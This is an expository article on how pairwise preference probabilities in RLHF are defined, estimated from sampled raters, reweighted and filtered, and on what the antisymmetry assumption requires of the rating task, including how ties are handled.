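# Reading a pairwise preference probability as the chance that a random person prefers one response, and what antisymmetry assumes

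## What a preference probability is

A preference probability is the chance that a person comparing two answers from a language model prefers a particular one. It is written P(y ≻ y' | x), where x is the prompt and y is the answer preferred over y'. Developers collect such comparisons because good behaviour is hard to write down as a formula but fairly easy to recognise. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known method that uses them, developers fit a statistical model to many comparisons, then train the language model to produce answers that the statistical model rates highly.

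x is the prompt, the text a user gives to the language model. y and y' are two responses to that prompt, and ≻ means "wins over". A rater is a person who reads both responses and says which is better. Each judgment produces a record of the prompt, the winning response and the losing response, and a collection of these records is called preference data.

The probability can't be observed directly, so it has to be estimated from labels. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) treat each label as a random draw that favours y with probability P(y ≻ y' | x). They warn that even if the true value is 0.8, a few labels can all favour y, and an estimate from those labels alone would be 1. With three labels, this happens about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

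### Scores and pairs

Developers fit two kinds of statistical model to preference data. A reward model takes a single response and gives it a score, r(x, y). A preference model takes both responses at once and outputs a probability. To get from scores to probabilities one needs a rule, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / [exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y'))] = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

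The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

The Bradley-Terry formula restricts which preference probabilities are possible. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, notes that t items form t(t − 1)/2 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the model has only t − 1 free numbers. For ten responses, that is 45 pairs and 9 free numbers. The model needs fewer numbers because it requires the odds of a over b, times the odds of b over c, to equal the odds of a over c. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this rule to a 1955 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Under the rule, if a beats b with probability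 0.7 and b beats c with probability 0.7, then a must beat c with probability of about 0.84. Real raters may or may not behave like that, so the Bradley-Terry model is a hypothesis about preference probabilities, which can be defined without it.

### The definition as a random experiment

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do define them without it. Their definition amounts to an experiment that one could actually run. Fix a prompt x and two responses y and y'. Draw a person Z at random from a distribution ν (the Greek letter nu), which is the rater population. Show Z the pair and record the choice. Then

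P(y ≻ y' | x) = Pr over Z ~ ν (Z prefers y to y' given x).

Munos and colleagues also explain how a preference model could learn this number. Suppose a share p of the population prefers y, and the model outputs q. Under cross-entropy, the standard training objective, the model's average score is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is highest at q = p. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the output is therefore the population share. They stress that this ideal value does not depend on which prompts and responses were in the training data, whereas the best-fitting reward model generally does. The value still depends on ν, which their definition does not specify.

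They also assume antisymmetry:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = 1 − P(y' ≻ y | x).

Antisymmetry implies that any response has a preference probability of exactly 1/2 against itself. For two different responses, the probabilities of preferring each over the other add up to 1 only if a rater must prefer exactly one of them, which depends on the answers that raters can give. Later papers sometimes treat antisymmetry as automatic. For instance, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) derives it from the fact that the preference model outputs probabilities, but that fact alone doesn't guarantee it.

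Suppose a user asks what inflation is. Response y explains it in three sentences using the price of bread, and response y' covers the history of central banking in a page. The rater population is 100 people, each equally likely to be drawn, and each must choose one response. If 70 choose y and 30 choose y', then P(y ≻ y' | x) = 0.70 and P(y' ≻ y | x) = 0.30, which add up to 1. A reward model that matched these probabilities would score y about 0.85 points above y', because log(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85.

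### One person who wavers, or many who differ

The same 0.70 can arise in different ways. All 100 people might find the choice close, with each picking the short answer 70% of the time. Or 70 people might always pick the short answer and 30 always pick the long one. The average is also 0.70 if 50 people pick the short answer 90% of the time and the other 50 pick it half the time.

In all of these cases, P(y ≻ y' | x) is the average over the rater population of p_Z, the chance that rater Z picks y on a given occasion. If everyone wavers alike, every p_Z is 0.7. If people have firm and differing views, every p_Z is 0 or 1. The two cases look the same in a dataset with one answer per randomly drawn rater, and telling them apart requires asking the same people repeatedly.

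Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and a mixture of three equally common types of people. The first type always prefers y₂ to y₁, and the other two prefer y₂ with probability 1/2. The probability that a random person prefers y₂ is therefore (1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 2/3, which isn't the probability for any of the three types. The result is the same whether 1/2 means that each person of that type is equally likely to choose either response, or that half of them prefer y₂ and half prefer y₁.

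If the 30 votes for the long answer are mistakes by people who mostly prefer the short one, clearer instructions or a slower pace might remove many of them. If they come from 30 people who want to read about central banks, a more careful rating task won't remove them, and a model that always gives the short answer will serve those people worse.

This also affects how to interpret a probability close to 1. Among people who waver, near-unanimity suggests a large gap in quality, because people make mistakes when the gap is small, but among people with firm views it means only that they agree. Suppose y and y' are identical except for a typing error in y', and all 100 raters notice it and choose y every time. Then P(y ≻ y' | x) = 1, even though the gap in quality is small. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that the Bradley-Terry model can match a probability of 1 only with an infinite difference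 in scores.

### Where the two readings come from

The wavering person came first. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out to explain why one observer, comparing the same two weights or handwriting specimens again and again, gives different answers. His proposal was that each specimen produces a reaction somewhere on an inner scale, that this reaction shifts from occasion to occasion, and that the observer reports whichever reaction happens to be higher. He defined the scale so that the reactions to any one specimen follow a normal distribution. In the simplest version, where the reactions to all specimens have the same spread s and do not influence each other, the chance of judging specimen 1 better than specimen 2 is

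Φ((S₁ − S₂) / (√2 · s)),

where S₁ and S₂ are the typical positions of the two specimens on the scale and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Thurstone then extended the law to a group whose members each judge every pair once. He was comfortable doing this for lifted weights but less so for handwriting, where he called the assumption safe "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. Judgments of chatbot answers surely resemble judgments of handwriting more than judgments of weight, and we should expect groups to split on contested topics.

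The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, unaware that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used the same formula for chess players in the late 1920s. They gave each item a positive "worth" π, set the chance that item i beats item j at π_i/(π_i + π_j), and treated the comparisons as independent trials. The score r in a reward model is the logarithm of π. The formula does not specify whether the trials come from one judge or many.

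Bradley and Terry recognized that differences between judges could matter. Bradley retells their example, in which two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, with five comparisons per taster for each pair of diets. The pooled results show almost no preference. The diets won 8, 12 and 10 times, and a chi-square test for differences between them gives 1.1, when significance at the 5% level requires roughly 6. But the first taster's counts were 1, 7 and 7, and the second's were 7, 5 and 3. A test for disagreement between the tasters gives about 8.5, which is above the same threshold. The fitted probability that the first diet beats the second is 0.10 for the first taster, 0.64 for the second and 0.37 in the pooled data. The example is small, with only two tasters and thirty comparisons, but it shows each taster's choices varying across repeated comparisons, the two tasters differing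 from each other, and a pooled probability that fits neither of them.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula from an axiom, in a book entitled *Individual Choice Behavior*. As Hamilton and colleagues present it, Luce's Choice Axiom concerns how often a chooser picks item i from a smaller set S, given how often the chooser picks each item from the full set T:

p_S(i) = p_T(i) / (sum of p_T(k) over all k in S).

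Removing options leaves the odds between the remaining ones unchanged. When S is a pair, the Bradley-Terry formula follows. The book's title indicates that Luce's chooser is a single person whose choices vary.

*Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (Block and Marschak, 1959; published in 1960) gave the idea a form that fits both readings equally well. In its model, a decision maker has several complete rankings of the options in mind and makes a choice by drawing one at random and following it. The probability of choosing a over b is then the total probability of the rankings that place a above b. The equations stay the same if each ranking belongs to a different person and a person is drawn at random instead, as long as each person answers only one question. Once people answer several questions, the two models can make different predictions, because a person with a fixed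 ranking uses it for every question, while the wavering decision maker may draw a new one each time.

Random utility models do the same with numbers in place of rankings. Each option has a fixed utility plus a random disturbance, and the chooser picks the option with the highest total. Normally distributed disturbances give Thurstone's model. Disturbances from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, give Bradley-Terry. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, introduce the disturbance to model people who deviate from rationality. That interpretation is natural for a single chooser but rather odd for a population, where the disturbance may just be differences in people's tastes.

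### From one overseer to a population

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a paper from the start of modern RLHF, also models one person whose choice can vary. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. They assumed that the probability of "a human overseer" preferring a clip depends exponentially on a hidden reward, summed over the clip. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the summed reward as the score. They also assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the choice is. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 · σ(difference) + 0.05, which cannot exceed 0.95.

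The labels from "the human" came from multiple contractors, but the model has one hidden reward, and an answer that goes against it counts as noise. Many later models keep this structure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a common extension that multiplies the utilities by a "rationality coefficient". The higher the coefficient, the more reliably the rater picks the option with the higher utility.

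Munos and colleagues drop the hidden reward and put the randomness in the draw of the rater. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues are even more explicit that the probability "comes from the randomness of the choice of the human we ask". Their formula is

p*(y ≻ y' | x) = E_h [ I{h prefers y to y' given x} ],

where E_h is an average over humans h, and I is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Each human in this formula has a settled answer.

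Read strictly, the later definition leaves no room for slips. Suppose all 100 people in the inflation example prefer the short answer, but each answers at random one time in ten. About 95% of the recorded choices will favour the short answer, and someone who applies the later definition to them will wrongly conclude that five people in a hundred prefer the long one. The 2017 model makes the opposite error on the population with 70 firm supporters of y and 30 of y', because it treats the 30 as mistaken about a reward that everyone shares. Real preference data presumably contain both slips and disagreement, so the average of p_Z is the safer definition because it allows for both.

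### A frequency, a forecast and a target

"P(y ≻ y' | x) = 0.70" can mean that 70% of the answers that members of a population would give favour y. Polling can check this claim, but whether it is true depends on ν and on how the question is asked.

A preference probability can also be a forecast about one rater whose answer is still unknown. If we know only that the rater was drawn from ν, the right forecast equals the frequency. If we know more, it can differ. In the pork example, 0.37 is a sensible forecast for an anonymous taster but a poor one for a taster whose record we have seen. A trained preference model's output on a new pair is a forecast of this kind. We can test it by collecting all the pairs to which the model gives 0.70 and checking whether new raters choose the favoured response about 70% of the time. Passing this test doesn't show that the forecast for each pair is accurate.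 A model that gives 0.70 to every pair passes even if half of the pairs have a true value of 0.50 and the other half 0.90.

The claim that a language model *ought* to give the responses this probability favors is normative, and no poll can establish it. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, also from 1927, Thurstone noted that the proportions in his law are not proportions of "correct" judgments, because there may be no objective standard of correctness. Even where a standard exists, the majority can be wrong. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer a fluent but false explanation of inflation, 0.70 is an accurate frequency and a good forecast of what another rater would prefer, but it is a bad reason to train a model to give that explanation.

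Even on pure matters of taste, a preference probability doesn't determine how a model should respond without a further premise. A probability of 0.70 for a short answer over a long one is equally compatible with a model that always gives the short answer, one that gives it 70% of the time, and one that first asks the user how much detail they want. Munos and colleagues supply a premise by proposing to look for a policy (a rule for producing responses) that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the RLHF framework leaves open whose preferences a model should follow.

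## Choosing whose preferences count and sampling the raters

Estimating a preference probability requires sampling people from the rater population ν. This means deciding who belongs to ν, knowing each member's chance of selection, and assigning raters in a way that doesn't depend on the prompt or the responses. Few preference datasets meet all three conditions, and collecting more labels doesn't fix the resulting errors.

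### Naming a population

ν could be the adults of a country, the users of a product, or the people qualified to judge an answer. The right choice depends on what the raters are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three possible roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgment, in which case a pool that resembles the designers is no defect. They may supply evidence that the designers couldn't get on their own. Or they may have authority over how the model behaves, and then a representative pool is a matter of fairness. A pool of software engineers might be ideal as a source of evidence about code, but it would have a weak claim to authority over how a chatbot discusses abortion.

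After choosing the population ν, researchers still have to recruit raters from it. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, had to choose between two filters that block unsuitable questions to a company's chatbot. They wanted the judgment of the chatbot's users, so they recruited people with similar characteristics through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. All were fluent English speakers aged 21 to 80 with an undergraduate degree, living in one of six countries. Kraus and Kroll caution that such platforms do not yet represent whole countries. Platform members are volunteers, so nobody knows how likely a given citizen is to end up in the sample. Quotas can match a sample to the census on age or gender, but the volunteers of each age may still differ from other people that age.

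### Why the choice of pairs should not matter, and when it does

The ideal preference probability does not depend on how developers sampled the prompts and responses, as Munos and colleagues argue, because their training objective has a separate term for each combination of a prompt and two responses. If ρ is the distribution of prompts, and π and π' are the policies that write the two responses, the term for (x, y, y') is

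ρ(x) · π(y | x) · π'(y' | x) · S(q),

where S(q) is the average cross-entropy score, which is highest when the preference model's output q equals p, the share of ν that prefers y. Sampling a pair more often multiplies S(q) by a larger number but does not move its peak. A developer could therefore collect comparisons of a weak model's responses this year and a strong model's next year, and use both to train the same preference model.

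The argument covers only pairs that could appear in the data, and Munos and colleagues add that with finite data or an imperfect model, the output may still depend on what was sampled. Missing pairs are a practical problem. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) sampled sets of four responses to everyday prompts from each of 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets included a response expressing traditional values, such as an emphasis on religion. Raters who see only the other sets cannot show whether they would have preferred such a response.

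There is a further condition, which the notation makes easy to miss. The value of p stays fixed only if every pair goes to raters from the same ν. If the mix of raters changes from pair to pair, a perfect model with unlimited data converges instead on

q = Pr over Z ~ ν(· | x, y, y') (Z prefers y to y' given x),

where ν(· | x, y, y') is the distribution of people who rate that particular pair. The output for a medical prompt may then describe doctors, while the output for a recipe describes people who like to cook.

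Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call the missing condition unconfoundedness, a term from causal inference. It requires that the answer a person would give to any comparison is statistically independent of which comparison they receive. This can easily fail when people write their own prompts. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like such answers more than other people do. A developer who sends the hard pairs to experts creates the same dependence on purpose.

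*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset with over 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree for science prompts, software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the language for prompts not in English. One company supplied the raters for general, science and code prompts, and another supplied the multilingual raters. The first company's raters mostly called one response "better", while the multilingual raters' verdicts clustered around no preference. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. We can't tell which from the data, because the two groups of raters also judged different prompts. Having programmers judge code is reasonable, and it makes the preference probability the chance that a random programmer, rather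 than a random person, prefers y.

### Correcting an unequal assignment

Suppose a user asks whether two common medicines are safe to take together. Response y explains the chemistry and the doses involved, and response y' gives short, plain advice. In ν, 20% of people have medical training and 80% do not. Those with training prefer y with probability 0.9, and the others prefer it with probability 0.4. The preference probability is

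P(y ≻ y' | x) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.50.

Now suppose the rating platform sends medical prompts mostly to people with training, so that 80 of the 100 raters have it. We expect 72 votes for y from them and 8 from the other 20 raters, which gives an estimate of 0.80. Ten thousand raters in the same proportions would also give 0.80.

If the platform recorded who had training, we can correct the estimate. We weight each rater by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the raters, which is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for people with training and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the rest. The weighted votes for y are 72 × 0.25 + 8 × 4 = 50, out of a total weight of 100, so the estimate returns to 0.50. Statisticians call this post-stratification. The corrected estimate is less precise because it depends heavily on the 20 raters without training. Its standard error, which is the typical size of the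 random error, is about 0.09, compared with 0.05 for 100 raters drawn directly from ν.

Reweighting works only if the raters in each group resemble the rest of that group. If the 20 untrained raters chose medical prompts because they have a chronic illness, they may like detail more than other untrained people do, and a weight of 4 will magnify the effect of that difference. Reweighting also requires some raters from every group, because a group with no raters has no votes to weight.

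Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this last problem with HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They used a version with synthetic labels that also score each comparison by the other goal, and trained three kinds of reward model that took the rater's goal as an input. When the goal always matched the type of prompt in training, all three were just under 55% accurate on comparisons where it did not match, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched comparisons. Each type of rater therefore has to see each type of prompt, in addition to having their type recorded.

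### The sampling error for one pair

Even perfect sampling leaves a large random error when few people rate each pair. If n raters drawn independently from ν give one answer each, the standard error of the share who choose y is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At p = 0.6 and n = 4, the standard error is √(0.24/4) ≈ 0.24, and the estimate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Most of the four raters will choose y, the response that most people prefer, only 48% of the time. They will split evenly 35% of the time, and most will choose y' 18% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 96 raters.

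The formula holds whether individual raters waver or have firm preferences that differ from one another's, as long as each label comes from a newly drawn person. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, which fits Kraus and Kroll's rule of thumb that tasks where more disagreement is expected need larger samples. In their study, each question received 16 answers on average.

Preference datasets rarely come close to that. Zhang and colleagues also released a dataset of 233,319 comparisons, and they highlight the 2,582 sets of responses that at least ten people rated. With ten raters, the standard error is still 0.15 at p = 0.6.

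### Borrowing strength from other pairs

With one to five labels per pair, getting usable probabilities requires fitting one model to all the pairs, so that the estimate for each pair also uses labels from similar pairs. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that this differs greatly from the Bradley-Terry model's original use in games between many players. Developers compare each response with very few others, so a reward model has to predict scores from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the text.

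Suppose 200 pairs each contrast a short explanation with a long one, and one person rates each pair. If 60% choose the short explanation, the standard error is about 0.03. But 60% is an estimate of the average probability over all 200 pairs, and it is right for each pair only if the pairs are alike in everything that affects the raters' choices. If half of the prompts come from children and half from graduate students, 60% could easily be wrong for both groups.

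Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain what this kind of pooling assumes. A limited set of features, such as topic, length and accuracy, must capture everything about the texts that affects people's preferences. Every combination of those features must also occur in the data. For the labels to describe a single population, the mix of raters must not change with the features.

They tested what happens when some combinations are rare. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and for following instructions, and chose the winner of each pair by a fixed rule that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and following instructions at three quarters. They then varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data. When it rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on new pairs with a negative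 correlation fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. A developer who tests a preference model only on pairs like those in its training data could miss this larger drop. This is a realistic worry, because the correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63.

### What is left after filtering

Many developers also remove answers that conflict. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe their procedure in detail. Three to five raters judged each pair independently, calling one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better", which the researchers coded as scores from −3 to 3 with no zero. Raters could also declare both responses invalid. For each pair, the researchers then

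1. kept the three most similar scores,
2. excluded the pair if even those three were spread over more than two points, which removed 10% of pairs,
3. averaged the three scores and rounded to the nearest whole number, and
4. excluded the pair if the result was 0, which removed another 22%.

This left 7,118 pairs. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw scores, 0.843 after the second step and 0.878 at the end.

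Suppose a pair has a true preference probability of 0.6 in favour of y and, for simplicity, that every rater answers "better" for one response or the other. With three raters, the pair survives only if all three agree. That happens 28% of the time, and 77% of the surviving labels favour y. With five raters, at least three always agree, so the three most similar scores are identical and even a 3–2 split enters the dataset looking unanimous. The label then favours y 68% of the time. Nobody can recover the 0.6 from the final label in either case.

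The filtered labels give the chance that a group of like-minded raters favours y, given that such a group formed. This is usually further from 0.5 than the population share is, so a preference model trained on these labels will tend to overstate how many people agree. The final kappa of 0.878 also overstates agreement, because the researchers kept answers that agreed. The raw kappa of 0.489 is a better guide to how much two random raters would agree.

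Wang, Bukharin and colleagues filtered the data to avoid training a reward model on pairs whose better response they couldn't identify with confidence. This is sensible if the aim is to find the response that most raters prefer, since close calls are mostly unhelpful for that. But when estimating what share of people prefer y, a share near one half is a legitimate answer, and deleting those pairs biases the data.

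Removing whole raters has a different effect, because it changes ν. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The remaining raters may well give better answers, but a probability estimated from them describes consistent people, and anyone reporting it should say so.

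### Datasets that record who the raters were

Reweighting is possible only if the data record who gave each answer. PRISM is the best-known dataset that does this. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and linked every rating to a pseudonymous profile with the rater's age, ethnicity, religion, education and stated values. The dataset includes UK and US samples matched to census data on age, gender and ethnicity. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, used the same data because few other datasets have the necessary features.

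PRISM is still not a random sample of humanity. All of its raters speak English and work through Prolific, and Kirk and colleagues report that the raters are disproportionately white, Western and educated. The raters also wrote their own prompts, so PRISM doesn't satisfy unconfoundedness either. For instance, older people asked more about elections and travel, and people in the US asked about abortion more often than people in any other region.

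This makes differences between groups harder to interpret. Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 language models by their raters' preferences and found that one model fell seven places when they counted only raters in Asia, while another rose seven places when they counted only raters in Africa. Some of this may reflect what people asked about, but raters still differed when they had asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists. Chance also affects the ranking, since any of the top ten models could plausibly come first with random samples of 100 people.

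### How far results change with the pool

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow of Prolific used larger samples, recruiting 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 language models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it came second and tenth for the same age groups. Participants chose their own topics, so these differences could also partly reflect what each age group likes to discuss.

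Their analysis shows how to reweight when each person belongs to several groups. The advantage of model i over model j for a given rater is

η = (θ_i − θ_j) + (Δu_i − Δu_j)/√3,

where θ_i is model i's baseline score and Δu_i adds up its adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group. The method uses partial pooling, which shrinks an adjustment towards zero unless the data support it, so that small groups don't produce wild estimates. To describe the whole population, Petrova and colleagues average the adjustments using census proportions as weights, add the result to the baseline score, and compute win probabilities from the adjusted scores.

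Anyone who wants P(y ≻ y' | x) to be the chance that a random person prefers y should reverse the last two steps, computing a probability for each group and then averaging the probabilities. Suppose the score difference is 3 for half the population and −1 for the other half. The Bradley-Terry formula gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.27, which average 0.61. Averaging the scores first gives a difference of 1 and a probability of 0.73. The two results converge as the groups become more alike.

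Changes in rank also don't show whether two groups would choose differently between the same two models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) measures this directly by calculating how often the majorities of two randomly drawn groups prefer different models in a pair. It reports substantial differences between groups of votes on LMArena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models.

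A survey by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to the ideal. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts drawn at random from a list of 60, and everyone who saw a given prompt chose one of the same four responses. Because the prompts were assigned at random, people's choice of topic can't explain the differences between them. Each prompt received about 5,000 answers, enough to bring the standard error of a share below 0.01. In every country, people differed widely in whether they preferred responses with religious or secular values, and in how much they favoured individual autonomy over security. The design yields precise figures for only 60 prompts. Because participants chose one response out of four, turning the shares into pairwise probabilities also requires a further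 assumption, such as Luce's Choice Axiom.

Even when groups differ, reweighting may not change a trained model much. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested this using PRISM in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They set targets for seven characteristics of US adults, such as age, religion and education, and designed a lottery over panels of 145 raters that meet the targets. They trained one model on all 57,750 pairs without weights, a second on the same pairs weighted by each rater's chance of selection in the lottery, and a third on the 5,737 pairs from a single panel. An LLM judge compared the models' answers against 75 principles that a broadly representative group of about 1,000 US adults had written and voted on. The weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. The panel model beat the unweighted one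 61.8% of the time.

The panel model's larger gain presumably comes from something other than representativeness, because Sana and colleagues prove that weighted training has the same objective as panel training averaged over every panel the lottery could draw. The extra gain may come from which panel happened to be drawn, or from repeated training on a smaller dataset. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US sample, so the panel matched the country's demographic proportions mostly with people from elsewhere. The 52.0% is probably the better guide to what reweighting achieved, but it also reflects a second change. The weighted model counted raters from the same group equally, however many comparisons each had made, while the unweighted model gave more influence to people who had made more.

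## Checking what antisymmetry assumes about the answers raters can give

Antisymmetry requires P(y ≻ y' | x) and P(y' ≻ y | x) to add up to 1. Whether they do depends more on the design of the rating task than on the raters' tastes. Raters who disagree about everything can still satisfy this rule, but 100 raters who all think two responses are equally good will violate it if the form lets them choose "tie".

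### Deriving the rule

We write f_z(y, y') for the chance that rater z picks y when y comes first and y' second. P(y ≻ y' | x) is the average of f_Z(y, y') over the rater population ν. P(y' ≻ y | x) is the average of f_Z(y', y), where the same pair is shown in the other order. Antisymmetry follows from three conditions.

1. Every rater picks exactly one response. When y comes first, rater z therefore picks y' with probability 1 − f_z(y, y').
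2. Order makes no difference. Rater z is just as likely to pick y' when it comes first, so f_z(y', y) = 1 − f_z(y, y').
3. Both orders go to the same population with the same question, so we can average over the same ν on both sides:

P(y' ≻ y | x) = E[f_Z(y', y)] = E[1 − f_Z(y, y')] = 1 − P(y ≻ y' | x).

The last step uses only the fact that the average of "1 minus something" is 1 minus the average. Antisymmetry therefore holds however much raters differ from one another. In the earlier example with three types of people, the probability is 2/3 for y₂ over y₁ and 1/3 for y₁ over y₂, although the types differ. Antisymmetry also holds when raters are weighted unequally, provided that each rater's weight is the same in both directions.

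The third condition is easy to break by accident. In the earlier example about combining two medicines, people with medical training preferred the detailed response y with probability 0.9, and other people preferred the plain response y' with probability 0.6. If the trained people all see y first and the others all see y' first, the two estimates add up to 1.5, even though every rater meets the first two conditions. Asking a different question for each estimate has the same effect. If 70% of people find y more helpful and 60% find y' safer, the sum is 1.3 even though nobody has contradicted themselves.

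The second condition often fails in practice, but developers can guarantee a sum of 1 by averaging over the two orders. A sum of 1 doesn't prove that individual raters ignore the order, though. If half of them always pick the first response and the other half pick the second, each response is chosen half the time in either order, and the sum is still 1.

Many researchers use antisymmetry as a convention and never test it. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, includes each comparison twice in its calibration tests, the second time with the responses swapped and the label reversed. That is sensible for checking a model that is antisymmetric by design. But the second label is deduced from the first, and a rater who saw the swapped pair might have answered differently.

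### What the rule fixes and what it leaves open

Setting y' = y in the antisymmetry equation gives P(y ≻ y | x) = 1 − P(y ≻ y | x), so the value must be 1/2. This describes a rater who guesses when shown two identical responses. But the formula of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, taken literally, gives 0, because nobody prefers a response to itself, so 1/2 has to be set by convention. Munos and colleagues use this convention in training when they subtract 1/2 from each preference probability, which makes the training signal less noisy without changing its average.

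For n responses to one prompt, a table of preference probabilities has n² entries. Antisymmetry sets the n entries on the diagonal to 1/2, and each entry above the diagonal determines its mirror image below. That leaves n(n − 1)/2 free numbers, or 6 out of 16 for four responses. Developers need to estimate each pair only once, which halves the labelling work.

Antisymmetry requires only that P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ a) add up to 1 for each pair. It doesn't constrain how different pairs relate, so it doesn't imply transitivity. If P(a ≻ b), P(b ≻ c) and P(c ≻ a) are all 0.9 and the reversed pairs are all 0.1, the table is antisymmetric but the preferences form a cycle. Antisymmetry doesn't imply the Bradley-Terry model either, because that model determines P(a ≻ c) from P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ c), while antisymmetry allows it to be any value between 0 and 1. Nor does it imply that raters agree, since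 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1 whether everyone is guessing or two halves of the population hold opposite views.

### Antisymmetric, skew-symmetric, reciprocal

The term "antisymmetric" is slightly wrong for preference probabilities. In linear algebra, a table A is antisymmetric, or skew-symmetric, if swapping the two items changes the sign of the entry, so that A(y, y') = −A(y', y). Probabilities are never negative, so a table P of preference probabilities can't have this property. P − 1/2 is antisymmetric, and turns 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.2 and −0.2. Some researchers use 2P − 1 instead, which runs from −1 to 1. Mathematicians who study graded preferences usually call P itself *reciprocal*. Papers on language models mostly use "antisymmetric" to mean that P and its reverse add up to 1, which causes no confusion once the reader knows this.

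The similar word *asymmetric* causes more trouble. Benavoli and Azzimonti call a relation asymmetric if a person who prefers a to b does not also prefer b to a. Hardly anyone would dispute this requirement on one person's preferences. For a population, it guarantees only that the share who prefer y and the share who prefer y' add up to *at most* 1. They add up to exactly 1 only if everyone prefers one of the two. Economists' axiom of completeness doesn't guarantee this, because a person with complete preferences can be indifferent.

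### When some raters won't choose

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe the general case with three possible answers: y, y', or neither. "Neither" covers ties, abstentions, refusals to judge, and responses that the rater can't compare. If α is the share of such answers and μ is the lead of y over y', meaning the share who prefer y minus the share who prefer y', then

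share who prefer y = (1 − α + μ)/2,
share who prefer y' = (1 − α − μ)/2.

Suppose we define P(y ≻ y' | x) as the chance that a random person strictly prefers y, and a share α of people prefer neither response. Then P(y ≻ y' | x) and P(y' ≻ y | x) add up to 1 − α. Antisymmetry requires them to add up to 1, so it fails by α.

Suppose 100 people compare two explanations of inflation that differ only in their examples. Twenty prefer y, ten prefer y', and seventy call it a tie. Here α = 0.7 and μ = 0.1, and the strict preferences add up to 0.3. Developers who need a single antisymmetric number have to decide what to do with the seventy. Whatever they do, the result has the form

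P(y ≻ y' | x) = 0.20 + 0.70 · c,

where c is the fraction of the undecided raters that they credit to y. The usual repairs amount to different choices of c.

| Repair | P(y ≻ y' \| x) | Share of undecided raters credited to y |
|---|---|---|
| Force a choice | 0.20 to 0.90 | whatever the raters do |
| Count a tie as half | 0.55 | 50% |
| Rao-Kupper model | 0.60 | 57% |
| Drop ties | 0.67 | 67% |
| Davidson model | 0.67 | 67% |

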